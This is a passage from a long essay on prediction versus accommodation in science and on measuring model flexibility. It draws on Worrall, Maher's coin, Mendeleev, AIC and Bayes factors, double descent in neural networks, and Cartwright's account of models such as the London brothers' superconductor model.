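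Mayo located the mistake in the phrase "no matter what". The teacher's average will fit the scores no matter what they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. Giere's conclusion requires that the fit be guaranteed even if the hypothesis is false, and he showed only that it is guaranteed whatever the data are.

### Worrall's two kinds of support

In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) accepts these examples and tries to save what is right in Giere's view. He describes a nineteenth-century physicist who already believes that light consists of waves and wants to know the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The physicist shines the light through two narrow slits a distance d apart, onto a screen a distance D away, and measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. According to the wave theory, the wavelength is dX/√(X² + D²).

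Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 metre away, and X is 1.18 mm. The wavelength is then 590 nm. Had X been 1.5 mm, the physicist would have concluded that the wavelength was 750 nm and been no less confident in the wave theory. The measurement gives anyone who already accepts that light is a wave a good reason to adopt the 590 nm version of the theory, but it gives someone who doubts the wave theory no reason to change their mind. Worrall calls this conditional support.

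The physicist can now replace the slits with a pair 0.25 mm apart. With a wavelength of 590 nm, the wave theory predicts that X will be 2.36 mm, with no parameter left to adjust. If the prediction comes true, it unconditionally supports both the wavelength and the general theory. Worrall thinks a general theory can also gain unconditional support when a result follows naturally from its central idea. For example, Copernicus's theory says that the Earth and Mars both circle the sun, which implies that Mars will appear to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. Ptolemaic astronomers had to add an extra circle to Mars's path to get the same effect.

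When support is conditional, a bad theory can fit the data as exactly as a good one. Worrall's example is a creationist who follows the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse and holds that God made the rocks with fossil-like shapes already in them. This creationist learns more about what God put in the rocks from every new fossil. The account fits the whole fossil record, but the fit gives nobody else a reason to become a creationist.

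The same distinction applies to the fits of a tuned model. When Ratcliff chose a drift rate to match how accurately students judged a patch of pixels, he could infer from their accuracy how good their evidence was, assuming that people accumulate evidence as his model describes. Their accuracy did little to support that assumption. The shape of the response time distribution was better evidence for it, because changing the drift rates could produce only some shapes.

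Counting a model's free parameters can sometimes separate the data used to build it from the data that could confirm it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, compare two models, z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f. Each has three free parameters, so three exact measurements are enough to fix their values.

| x | y | Measured z | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
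| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 11.1 |

Both models fit the first three measurements perfectly, so if they started out equally credible, they still are after those three. The fourth measurement refutes the second model.

This division disappears when the data contain random error. No measurement then fully determines a parameter, and each one can change both the best parameter values and how well the data support each model. Steele and Werndl describe a study in which Willett and colleagues tried to explain a rise in atmospheric humidity between 1973 and 2003. They compared a climate model that included human and natural influences with one that included only natural influences. They used the humidity data to set the strength of each influence, and then used the same data to argue for the model with both. That model was bound to fit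 at least as well, because setting its human influence to zero turns it into the other one. But the data ruled out zero, and no strength of the natural influence alone gave a satisfactory fit. Their argument is reasonable, although it breaks the rule against using data twice.

### Maher's coin

In 1988 Patrick Maher offered an example in which prediction seems obviously better than fitting known results. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence of heads and tails. Adel watches, writes down the sequence, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Peter predicted all 100 results before the first toss. His first 99 predictions were right, and he also predicted heads for toss 100. Most people would bet heavily on heads if they heard it from Peter, but not if they heard it from Adel.

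Maher's explanation is that Peter probably has a reliable way of foreseeing the tosses. Even if we first thought the odds against this were a billion to one, his success would make luck by far the less likely explanation, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Adel's list, by contrast, would have matched the tosses whether or not he could reliably foresee them.

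The difference comes from what we learn about the two people. Hudson calculates that heads on toss 100 has a probability of about one half in Adel's case, if we doubt that he can foresee tosses, and close to 1 in Peter's. The gap would vanish if we already knew that Adel's method was reliable. Marc Lange pointed out that it also vanishes if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, because we would then expect the pattern to continue regardless of who wrote it down or when. Lange concluded that an accommodated list is suspect when it looks like an arbitrary string of separate claims, since the truth of some of them is then no reason to expect the next to be true.

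Maher's example is persuasive partly because a list of tosses contains no mechanism to examine, so we can judge the theory only by Peter's record. Someone who reads a physics paper can usually check the derivation as well.

### Why accommodation might be a warning sign

Few philosophers still hold strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivists hold that it is a sign of some other merit in a theory or the person who produced it. Maher suggests that this merit is a reliable method, and there are several other candidates.

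Peter Lipton argues that theorists who know which result they have to reach may force their theories to reach it by adding an awkward assumption, as the phlogiston chemists did, and may judge that assumption too kindly because it is their own. Someone who does not know the result cannot do this. Other scientists could in principle look for the awkward assumption directly, but they may misjudge it too, so they have some reason to be wary whenever they learn that a theorist built a theory to fit the data.

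Roger White compares a theorist to an archer aiming at the truth. If a theory agrees with data it was not designed to fit, the agreement is some evidence that the theorist's aim is good, whereas good aim is not needed to explain agreement with data the theory was designed to fit. White thinks this difference would remain even for scientists who knew all the available evidence, because nobody fully knows how reliable their own instruments and standards of judgement are.

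Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober think the main danger is overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we cannot inspect the theories, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case. But if we can see both theories and compare them with a formal measure that balances fit against the number of parameters, it no longer matters that Penny predicted part of the data.

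Hitchcock and Sober's account also explains why accommodation is often harmless. Their example, which Douglas and Magnus (2013) repeat in *State of the field*, is Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 cm, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 cm wide. She would gain nothing by guessing the width first. Annie's method even has an advantage over Penny's, because Annie used more data to build her theory.

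### The case that history is irrelevant

Opponents of predictivism point out that a theory has the same consequences no matter who wrote it or why. Alan Musgrave described two scientists who reach the same theory, one using a certain result and the other not. It seems absurd that the result should support the theory when the second scientist presents it but not when the first does. Worrall's answer is to ask whether anyone *needed* the result to fix part of the theory, which does not depend on what either scientist was thinking. Robin Collins added that nobody has to explain why a theory implies a result, since that is a matter of logic. The theorist's choice of such a theory may need explaining, but that choice is a fact about the theorist.

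Howson argued that ordinary probability already accounts for the cases that make predictivism attractive. Suppose two theories start with a 50% chance each. The first implies a particular result. The second has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result, so that version starts at 5%. When the result is observed, the other nine versions are ruled out. The first theory rises to 91% and the remaining version of the second to 9%. The calculation doesn't depend on when or why anyone wrote the theories. In Howson's own example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, the first theory is general relativity and the second is Newton's theory, with the flattening of the sun as a free parameter set to match Mercury's orbit.

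This account convincingly explains why tuning counts against a theory, but how much it counts depends on the starting probabilities. John Earman, whom Mayo quotes on her blog Error Statistics, thought it was not at all clear that general relativity deserved a higher starting probability than rivals built to match it.

The history of a hypothesis can also contain information that the hypothesis does not. Mayo discusses a study, described by Leslie Kish in 1959, that compared many features of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If researchers make 100 comparisons between unrelated things, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. A reader who sees only one of those five in print cannot tell from the hypothesis and its fit that about 95 other comparisons failed the test. In this case, it matters a great deal whether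 the researchers chose the hypothesis before or after they looked at the data.

David Harker thinks it is time to leave predictivism behind, though he concedes that some weak versions may be true. He sees prediction as a fallible sign that a theory explains things well, a sign scientists do not need if they can judge the explanation directly. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists never have a complete view of a theory and its evidence, so such signs are useful. The two sides differ little, mainly about how often scientists can judge a theory well enough to ignore where it came from.

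Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that scientists can nearly always ignore whether a theory predicted the data or was built to accommodate them. Syrjänen accepts that overfitting and forced assumptions are real problems, but argues that novel prediction has problems too, and that scientists can often make up for its modest advantage by accommodating more data. Syrjänen also questions the inference from a striking prediction to the truth of a theory. Many scientists compete to make such predictions over long periods, and some will succeed even with false theories. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. Syrjänen would rather judge a theory by the predictions that follow from its content, including how specific they are and how much they cover, whether or not anyone knew the results beforehand.

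### Mendeleev's three elements

The standard historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869, which arranged the known elements by atomic weight and left gaps for unknown ones. In 1871 he described in detail the elements he expected to fill three of the gaps. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and all three closely resembled his descriptions. Maher stressed that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before the third discovery. By Maher's account, the first two successful predictions impressed chemists much more than the table's success with known elements had.

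Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, examined the historical record and found little support for this story. They concluded that accommodations played an equal role in the table's success, especially the accommodation of argon, the first noble gas discovered. Mendeleev had left no gap for argon, and chemists had to find a place for it afterwards. The medal is also weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Mendeleev shared it with Julius Lothar Meyer, who had produced a similar table but was not known for such predictions.

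The historian Stephen Brush disagrees about Mendeleev's case. He found that Mendeleev's predictions did help to persuade chemists, although physicists had cared little whether results such as the bending of starlight were new. Historians may never settle the matter, because chemists learned of the predictions and the table's success with known elements at the same time.

Mendeleev's predictions also may not all have tested the periodic table. *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions* presents evidence that two other chemists predicted gallium and scandium using triads, an older way of grouping three similar elements in which the middle one has roughly the average atomic weight of the other two. Strontium, for example, has an atomic weight of about 88, midway between calcium at 40 and barium at 137. If triads led to the same two elements, their discovery did not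 favour the periodic table over the older rule. Germanium was a better test, as was Mendeleev's claim that the atomic weight of uranium was 240 rather than the accepted 120. Judging Mendeleev by his record, as we judged Peter, also means counting his failures, which include a late discussion of elements lighter than hydrogen.

### Faked data and preregistration

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that, other things being equal, we should trust data more when a hypothesis was chosen to fit them than when it predicted them. A scientist who has already made a prediction has a motive to invent or distort data that agree with it, whereas one who collects the data first has no hypothesis to protect and can choose one that fits. Dellsén's examples include Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one.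 Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1, and the statistician Ronald Fisher later concluded that someone had falsified most of the data to match the theory.

The advantage is real but may be small. Suppose a hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true if the data are accurate and a 30% chance if they are not. Raising our confidence in the data from 95% to 99% raises the probability of the hypothesis only from 77.5% to 79.5%. Dellsén thinks that most cases involve both some advantage of this kind and some advantage of prediction, with no obvious way to compare them, which may be why scientists have often shown no preference.

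Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, replies that scientists who accommodate data also have favourite hypotheses, and that preregistration removes much of the difference. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. This protects better against selective reporting than against fabrication, since a dishonest researcher can file a plan and then make up results to suit it. Choi admits that researchers often depart from their plans and that the evidence on how well preregistration works is mixed. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration may help readers judge how severe a test was in Mayo's sense, but not in Popper's.

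Choi uses a variation on Lange's coin to illustrate the use of a plan. A paper reports 20 tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which looks like strong evidence of a pattern. But the preregistered plan was for 35 tosses, and the researcher had left out 15 results from an irregular sequence to make the rest alternate.

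## The view that flexibility should be measured and charged for

Preregistration limits how much researchers can adjust an analysis after seeing the results. Many statisticians would rather let them adjust a model as much as they like and then lower its score for flexibility, so that a flexible model gets less credit than a rigid one that fits equally well.

It also doesn't matter to them whether the data were new. Evans argues that psychologists should judge a model on all the known data about a process, using methods that reward accurate but tightly constrained predictions. Researchers discovered many new phenomena by testing the predictions of the Rescorla-Wagner model of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to salivate at the sound of a bell. This made the model very useful, but Evans would not accept it as the best explanation of conditioning if other models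 predict the known data much better.

### Akaike's criterion

To decide how much to deduct, we need to know how much a model's fit improves just because the model is adjustable. Suppose someone takes ten readings of a fixed quantity, using an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The model has one parameter, the average of the readings. The squared distances between the readings and this average will add up to about 9. If the person takes ten more readings, their squared distances from the old average will add up to about 11. The old average is closer to the readings it was calculated from because it partly reflects their errors.

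Statisticians usually measure fit by the likelihood, L, which is the probability that a model gives to the data. In this example, the log of the likelihood drops by half of any increase in the sum of squares, so fitting one parameter made the model look better by (11 − 9)/2 = 1. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that under fairly general conditions, and with enough data, every free parameter inflates the log likelihood by about 1. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, subtracts this amount. Romeijn, in *Inherent Complexity*, writes it as

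AIC = 2 log L − 2k,

where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and k is the number of free parameters. The model with the highest score wins. (Most statisticians reverse the signs and look for the lowest score.) An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, replaces 2k with k log m, where m is the number of data points. An extra parameter then has to make the data √m times as probable, which is 10 times for 100 data points and 100 times for 10,000.

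Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober introduced philosophers to this work in 1994 and used it to explain why ad hoc theories tend to predict badly. For example, an astronomer might add another circle to a planet's orbit whenever its observed positions stop matching the tables. Each circle adds free parameters for its size, speed and starting position. The fit always improves, but with enough circles the model overfits the observations and predicts worse. This explanation doesn't require nature to be simple or depend on what the astronomer was thinking.

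AIC assumes that the new data will come from the same source as the old. It can help estimate how well Balmer's formula would match new measurements of the same hydrogen lines, but not how well a similar formula would work for oxygen.

Forster and Sober also noticed that someone could cheat by writing down the fourth-degree curve through the five noisy points, with its numbers already filled in, and calling it a model with no free parameters. The curve would fit perfectly and incur no penalty for flexibility. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* (2022) sensibly proposes comparing only models that we have some reason to consider apart from the current data. This excludes the curve, because nobody would have proposed it before seeing the readings. But then a score cannot entirely replace knowledge of a model's history, though Hitchcock and Sober hoped it could, because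 we still need to know whether the data suggested the list of models.

### The Bayesian penalty

Bayesian methods penalize flexibility without counting parameters. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, explain this with a friend who likes pranks and offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore. Suppose you think the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it comes up heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to do this, whereas a fair coin had a probability of 1/32, so the odds are now 32 to 1 that the coin has two heads. The fair-coin hypothesis is compatible with all 32 possible sequences of five tosses, so its probability is divided among them.

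The same reasoning could expose people who copied mathematical tables. In a table of 1,000 sines, about 100 values end in a 5 before rounding, and the compiler can round each of them up or down with little harm. Some compilers chose at random. If a rival's table had the same pattern of rounding, the chance of this happening independently was one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Independent work was a very poor explanation of the match because it could have produced any pattern.

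To score a model with a free parameter, a statistician first assigns a probability, called the prior, to each value the parameter might have. This is done before looking at the data. The statistician then works out how probable each value makes the data. The model's score is the average of these results, weighted by the prior. Flexibility usually lowers this average, as it did for Howson's theory with ten possible parameter values. AIC instead starts with the result for the best-fitting value and subtracts a fixed amount.

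### Mercury's orbit

The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves slightly with each orbit. As seen from Earth, it advances by 5,599 arc-seconds per century, where an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves about 43 unexplained.

Astronomers tried to explain the remainder of Mercury's perihelion advance with an unseen planet called Vulcan, rings of matter around the sun, or a slightly flattened sun. Simon Newcomb proposed that gravity might weaken with distance raised to a power slightly greater than 2. Each proposal had a quantity they could adjust to give the right advance. General relativity gave 42.9 arcseconds per century without an adjustable quantity.

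Jefferys and Berger calculated how a Bayesian in the early 1920s should have weighed these explanations. They took their figures from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor gave the observed value as 41.6 arc-seconds, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.0.

If general relativity is right, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The curve's height at 41.6 is 0.16, which is the probability per arc-second. A measurement of exactly 42.9 would have given 0.20.

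The adjustable Newtonian theory needs a prior for the size of the unexplained advance. Jefferys and Berger reasoned that small values were more plausible than large ones, because Newton's theory had worked so well, and that a forward shift in the orbit was as likely as a backward one. An effect of 100 arc-seconds would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. They therefore used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds. Adding the measurement error raises the standard deviation to 50.04, and the height of the resulting curve at 41.6 arc-seconds is 0.0056.

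The ratio of the two heights, known as the Bayes factor, is 28.6 in favour of relativity. The Newtonian theory fits better, because it can be adjusted to match 41.6 exactly, while relativity misses by 1.3. At its best setting, the Newtonian theory makes the measurement 1.24 times as probable as relativity does. But averaging over all its settings reduces that probability by a factor of about 35. Physicists call this reduction an Ockham factor. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that it arises because the range of parameter values possible beforehand is usually much wider than the range the data allow.

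No width for the bell curve brings the ratio below 27.76, so the result depends little on the seemingly arbitrary choice of 50. For any prior that is symmetrical about zero and declines on both sides, the ratio is at least 15. The assumption of symmetry matters more, because some explanations allow a shift in only one direction. A flattened sun, for example, would only push Mercury's orbit forwards, and using just the forward half of the original bell curve would double its height and cut the ratio to about 14.

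A Bayes factor also has to be multiplied by the prior odds. An astronomer who initially favoured the adjustable Newtonian theory by 100 to 1 should still have favoured it by 3.5 to 1 after this measurement.

For the same measurement, AIC favors relativity by a factor of only about 2.2, with the Newtonian theory's better fit offsetting about a fifth of its penalty. This result is much weaker because AIC penalizes a parameter by the same amount whether it could have shifted the orbit by 5 arc-seconds or by 500.

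### Why counting parameters is not enough

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in flexibility. The psychologists In Jae Myung and Mark Pitt illustrated this with two laws that relate the strength of a stimulus, x, to how strong it feels, y. Stevens's law is y = ax^b, and Fechner's law is y = a log(x + b). Each has two free parameters, so AIC and BIC penalise them equally. But Stevens's law can describe a curve that flattens out, a straight line, or a curve that gets steeper. With a = 1 and stimuli of 1, 2 and 4, it gives 1, 1.4 and 2 if b is 0.5, and 1, 4 and 16 if b is 2. Fechner's law can only describe a curve that flattens out, if a is positive. When Myung, Pitt and colleagues simulated noisy data from Fechner's law, Stevens's law often fitted the data better than Fechner's law did.

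Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, also reject the idea that a parameter count fully captures complexity, and study how well a model can fit diverse patterns of data. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish this flexibility from the number of meaningful parts in a model. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions.

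Romeijn gives a more extreme example. Take the curve

y = (H/2)(1 − cos αx),

where H is at least as large as the highest reading. It swings up and down between 0 and H, and its single free parameter, α, determines how rapidly. If the points have randomly chosen x values, some value of α will bring the curve as close as we like to all of them. (This doesn't work for evenly spaced points, because the height of the curve at x = 1 already determines its height at x = 2.)

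Suppose H is 10 and we want the curve to pass within 0.1 of each reading. For a single reading near the middle of the range, about one value of α in 79 works. For five such readings at once, about one in three billion works. But α can be as large as we like, so infinitely many values succeed. If we judge simplicity by counting parameters, this curve appears simpler than a straight line, because it has one parameter and the line has two.

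A Bayesian average can handle this model, but AIC cannot do so properly because its formula assumes a single best fit. When a sixth reading arrives, about 78 of every 79 curves that fitted the first five will miss it, so the model gave little probability to its value. A low-degree polynomial that fitted the earlier readings would probably need only a small change. Romeijn concludes that any solution needs some kind of prior. He also warns that judgments of how varied a model's possible patterns are may be partly subjective, because they depend on which patterns we count as similar.

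### Measuring the share of possible results

Roberts and Pashler's diagrams suggest a more direct way to measure flexibility, by how much of the graph is shaded. In 2015 Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed such a measure, called model flexibility analysis. It gives the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. Suppose an experiment yields two percentages and we divide the range of each into ten equal parts, making 100 possible results. If a model can produce 20 of them by changing its parameters, its flexibility is 20%.

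Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) replied in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* that this is not a reliable measure of complexity. They showed that it can fail even when one model is a special case of another, where the more general model is clearly more complex. One difficulty is that any such count depends on the size of the cells. In an experiment with three measurements, a model with one parameter traces a line through the space of results and a model with two parameters traces a surface. Neither fills any volume, so the share of cells each model reaches approaches zero as the cells shrink.

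Evans and colleagues recommend established methods instead, including the Bayes factor, cross-validation and normalized maximum likelihood. In cross-validation, researchers fit the model to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. Normalized maximum likelihood divides the model's best fit to the actual data by the sum of its best fits to every possible data set. Suppose a coin comes up heads twice in two tosses. A model that allows any bias fits this perfectly, with a likelihood of 1. It could also have fitted two tails with a likelihood of 1, and each of the two mixed sequences with a likelihood of 1/4. The four likelihoods add up to 2.5, so the model's score is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The fair-coin model gives each sequence a likelihood of 1/4, and these add up to 1, so its score is 0.25. If the tosses had been heads and then tails, the flexible model would have scored 0.1 and the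 fair-coin model would still have scored 0.25.

This improves on counting cells, but Roberts and Pashler also wanted to know which results were plausible. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, addresses this with two distributions. The prior predictive describes what the theory predicts before we see the data, and the data prior describes which results are plausible in the experiment.

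In the example with 100 possible results, suppose that only 25 were at all plausible and the model could produce 19 of them. The model had little chance of failing, even though it can produce just 20% of all results. A good fit would be much more impressive from a model that could produce half of the 100 results but only two of the plausible ones. However, someone has to decide which results were plausible, and defenders and critics of a theory may well disagree. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026) examines a similar question about economists' models of risk.

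### Double descent

All these methods assume that flexibility should count against a model. In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers became very interested in models whose flexibility didn't seem to hurt their predictions. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, which a computer tunes on a set of training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could learn the labels of a set of photographs perfectly, even after the researchers had replaced the correct labels with random ones. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also learned them perfectly, and then did well on new photographs.

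Textbooks had taught that as a model gains parameters, its errors on new data first fall, because it can capture more of the pattern, and then rise, because it begins to fit the noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended this curve in work published in 2019. The error peaks at about the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Adding more parameters can then lower the error again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern the researchers called double descent.

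Later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape in modern neural networks. They also found that more training data can make a model worse. A model may have many more parameters than it needs to fit a small data set, but just enough to fit a larger one, which puts it at the peak.

The fourth-degree curve through five points is exactly at this peak, because only one setting of its parameters fits, even if the resulting curve is wild. With fifty parameters there would be infinitely many perfect fits, and some would be much less wild. One might follow the straight line almost everywhere, with a very narrow spike at each reading to match it, and still give about 12 at x = 6.

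In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when something like this happens in linear regression, and called it benign overfitting. It can happen when the real pattern depends on a few strong inputs and the model also has a large number of weak, irrelevant ones. The method chooses the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This fit can capture the pattern with the strong inputs and match the errors in the training data by giving each irrelevant input a tiny coefficient. On a new example, the irrelevant inputs take different values and their contributions mostly cancel out. In a simple case with n training examples and a much larger number, N, of equally weak irrelevant inputs, fitting the errors shifts a new prediction by roughly √(n/N) times the typical error. For 100 examples and 10,000 irrelevant inputs, that is about a tenth. If the irrelevant inputs are too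 strong, they also absorb part of the real pattern, which makes predictions less accurate.

Overfitting is sometimes more harmful than this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where the model is roughly right everywhere but clearly worse for having fitted the noise, and from catastrophic overfitting, where it fits the training data and is wrong everywhere else. Catastrophic overfitting occurs at the peak of double descent. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), practical cases often lie between benign and harmful, but much closer to benign. It also treats double descent as better understood than the question of why fitting noise can do so little damage, and largely separate from it.

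### A preference for simple solutions

When infinitely many models fit the data perfectly, a method needs some way to choose a good one. Researchers call the assumptions that guide this choice an inductive bias, and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases. In neural networks the bias is often implicit. The design of the network and the way the computer adjusts it tend to lead to simple solutions, even though nobody writes down a rule favouring them.

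In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks or requires a new theory. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms. Normally we would prevent overfitting by allowing only the first few powers of x. Wilson allows all of them but adds a penalty of γ^j w_j² for each coefficient w_j, where j is the power of x and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. The fitted polynomial therefore relies on high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

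Wilson fitted a 150th-degree polynomial of this kind. It described simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and it could also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also compared a second-degree polynomial with two 15th-degree polynomials, one ordinary and one with the penalty. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others for every amount of training data.

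The penalty has not disappeared from this account, but it no longer depends on the number of parameters. Wilson explains it with a mathematical guarantee that predates modern deep learning. Suppose we choose a way of encoding models before seeing the data. Then, with high probability, a model's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than

√[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

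where C is the number of bits needed to store the fitted model, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of parameters doesn't appear. A network with a billion parameters can have a good guarantee if its fitted values compress into a small file.

Suppose we have a million training examples that fall into ten equally common classes, and we set δ at 5%. The next table shows the guarantee for three models that all fit the training labels perfectly. The first file size is made up, and the other two are roughly the smallest that could hold the extra information.

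| Training labels | Size of the fitted model | Maximum error rate on new data |
|---|---|---|
| A simple pattern | 10,000 bits | 5.9% |
| The same pattern with 1% of labels wrong at random | 122,500 bits | 20.6% |
| Entirely random | 3.3 million bits | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and a model may do much better, but they show why a perfect fit can mean different things. To reproduce random labels, a model has to store every one, because they have no shorter description. Wilson also reports a Bayesian measure that can distinguish these cases, the average probability that a model gives to the training data. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model with an explicit prior, perfectly fitted photographs with some altered labels and still predicted reasonably well. As Wilson altered more labels, the average probability fell, although the fit remained perfect.

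A preference for simplicity helps only if the real pattern is simple in the relevant sense. Dubova and colleagues similarly argue that simplifying assumptions in general improve predictions from noisy data when they are right, but prevent a model from capturing the pattern when they are wrong. Wilson suggests preferring simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones, so that enough data can overcome a mistaken preference.

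### When a perfect fit is still a warning

The old warning about perfect fits applies fully to a model that has about as many free parameters as data points and nothing to steer it toward simple solutions. Such a model is close to the peak in prediction error, where fitting noise does the most damage. A perfect fit should worry a psychologist who adjusts a dozen parameters by least squares to match fifteen averages.

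A perfect fit to the training data doesn't show whether a very large network is good or bad, because the network would have fitted random labels just as well. Roberts and Pashler's objection therefore applies especially strongly to that fit. Machine learning researchers mostly accept this and judge a network by its errors on examples kept out of training. Those examples usually come from the same source as the training data. If a network is trained on photographs, a low error rate on them is good evidence that it will do well on more photographs of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on a different kind.

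## The view that models made for one situation are often the best science has

A model that works for only one kind of case can still be the best available description of that case. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks this is normal even in physics. In her view, scientists rarely get a model of a real situation just by applying a general theory. They build the model for the situation, and the theory is one of the tools they use.

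### Why laws need help

Newton's second law relates the force on a body to its mass and acceleration, but it doesn't specify what the force is, which a physicist must also know to work out how the body will move. Frigg's *Models and Theories* explains Cartwright's point with the word "work". Someone who has spent the morning answering emails and revising a paper has been working, and the work consists of those tasks rather than something done in addition to them. Similarly, exerting a force always consists in doing something more specific, such as attracting another body by gravity or repelling it electrically. Newton's law therefore applies only once somebody has described the situation in more concrete terms.

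The law of gravity describes how planets move, but other cases are harder. To model a spring that gradually stops bouncing, a physicist adds a friction term to the equation for an ideal spring. If models are supposed to come from theory, the theory has to justify that term, or the correction is ad hoc. Cartwright, Shomar and Suárez (1995) argued in *The tool box of science* that physicists do not actually build models this way. They regarded theory as one tool among several, along with instruments, mathematical techniques and methods of approximation. Morgan and Morrison (1999), in *Models as mediating instruments*, likewise hold that models are partly independent of both theories and the world, which is why scientists can use them to investigate both.

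Some models use no general theory. After the First World War, the biologist Umberto D'Ancona wanted to know why predators had become a larger share of the fish in the Adriatic while the fisheries were closed. The mathematician Vito Volterra assumed that prey multiply at a rate a and that each predator eats them at a rate b. Without prey, predators die off at a rate c, and each prey fish adds d to their growth rate. Both populations then rise and fall in cycles, with averages of c/d prey and a/b predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate f changes these averages to (c + f)/d and (a − f)/b. If a is 1, c is 0.5 and f is 0.2, fishing raises the average number of prey by 40% and lowers the average number of predators by 20%. Stopping fishing reverses both changes, which explains why the predators' share grew. Frigg notes that Volterra used only what fishermen knew and some mathematics, without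 Darwin's theory or any other biological theory.

### The London brothers' superconductor

Cartwright and colleagues based their argument on a model of superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. In the early 1930s most physicists thought of a superconductor as a perfect conductor, the limiting case of an ordinary metal. According to Maxwell's equations, the general theory of electricity and magnetism, the magnetic field deep inside a perfect conductor cannot change. If the metal is cooled before a magnet is brought near, the field should stay out. If the magnet is there first, the field should remain trapped inside after cooling. But in 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld reported that the metal seemed to expel the field even when the magnet was there first.

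Potters, in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning*, follows the steps by which the brothers Fritz and Heinz London dealt with this in 1935. They began with an equation that others had used for perfect conductors, Λ dJ/dt = E, in which an electric field E makes the current J accelerate. Here Λ = m/ne², where m and e are the electron's mass and charge and n is the number of electrons per cubic centimetre that carry the current. Combining this with Maxwell's equations shows that the quantity

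Λ(∇×J) + H/c

never changes, where H is the magnetic field, c is the speed of light and ∇×J measures how the current swirls around each point. The quantity could have any value to begin with, and a trapped field corresponds to a value other than zero. The Londons objected that the old equation "contains too many possibilities". They postulated that the quantity is always zero. It then follows that the magnetic field fades with depth x as e^(−x/λ), where λ = c√Λ, so it survives only in a surface layer about a hundred-thousandth of a centimetre thick.

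Maxwell's equations came from theory, but the Londons chose the zero to agree with the experiment, so in a sense they fitted it. A free parameter normally makes a model more flexible, but this choice made the model less flexible because it ruled out every trapped field that the old equation had allowed. The model also predicted the thickness of the surface layer, and David Shoenberg later tested that prediction. It still had a free parameter, n, because nobody had an independent value for it. Later measurements found layers of roughly the right size, though usually thicker than the formula gives.

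### Did the Londons derive their model from theory?

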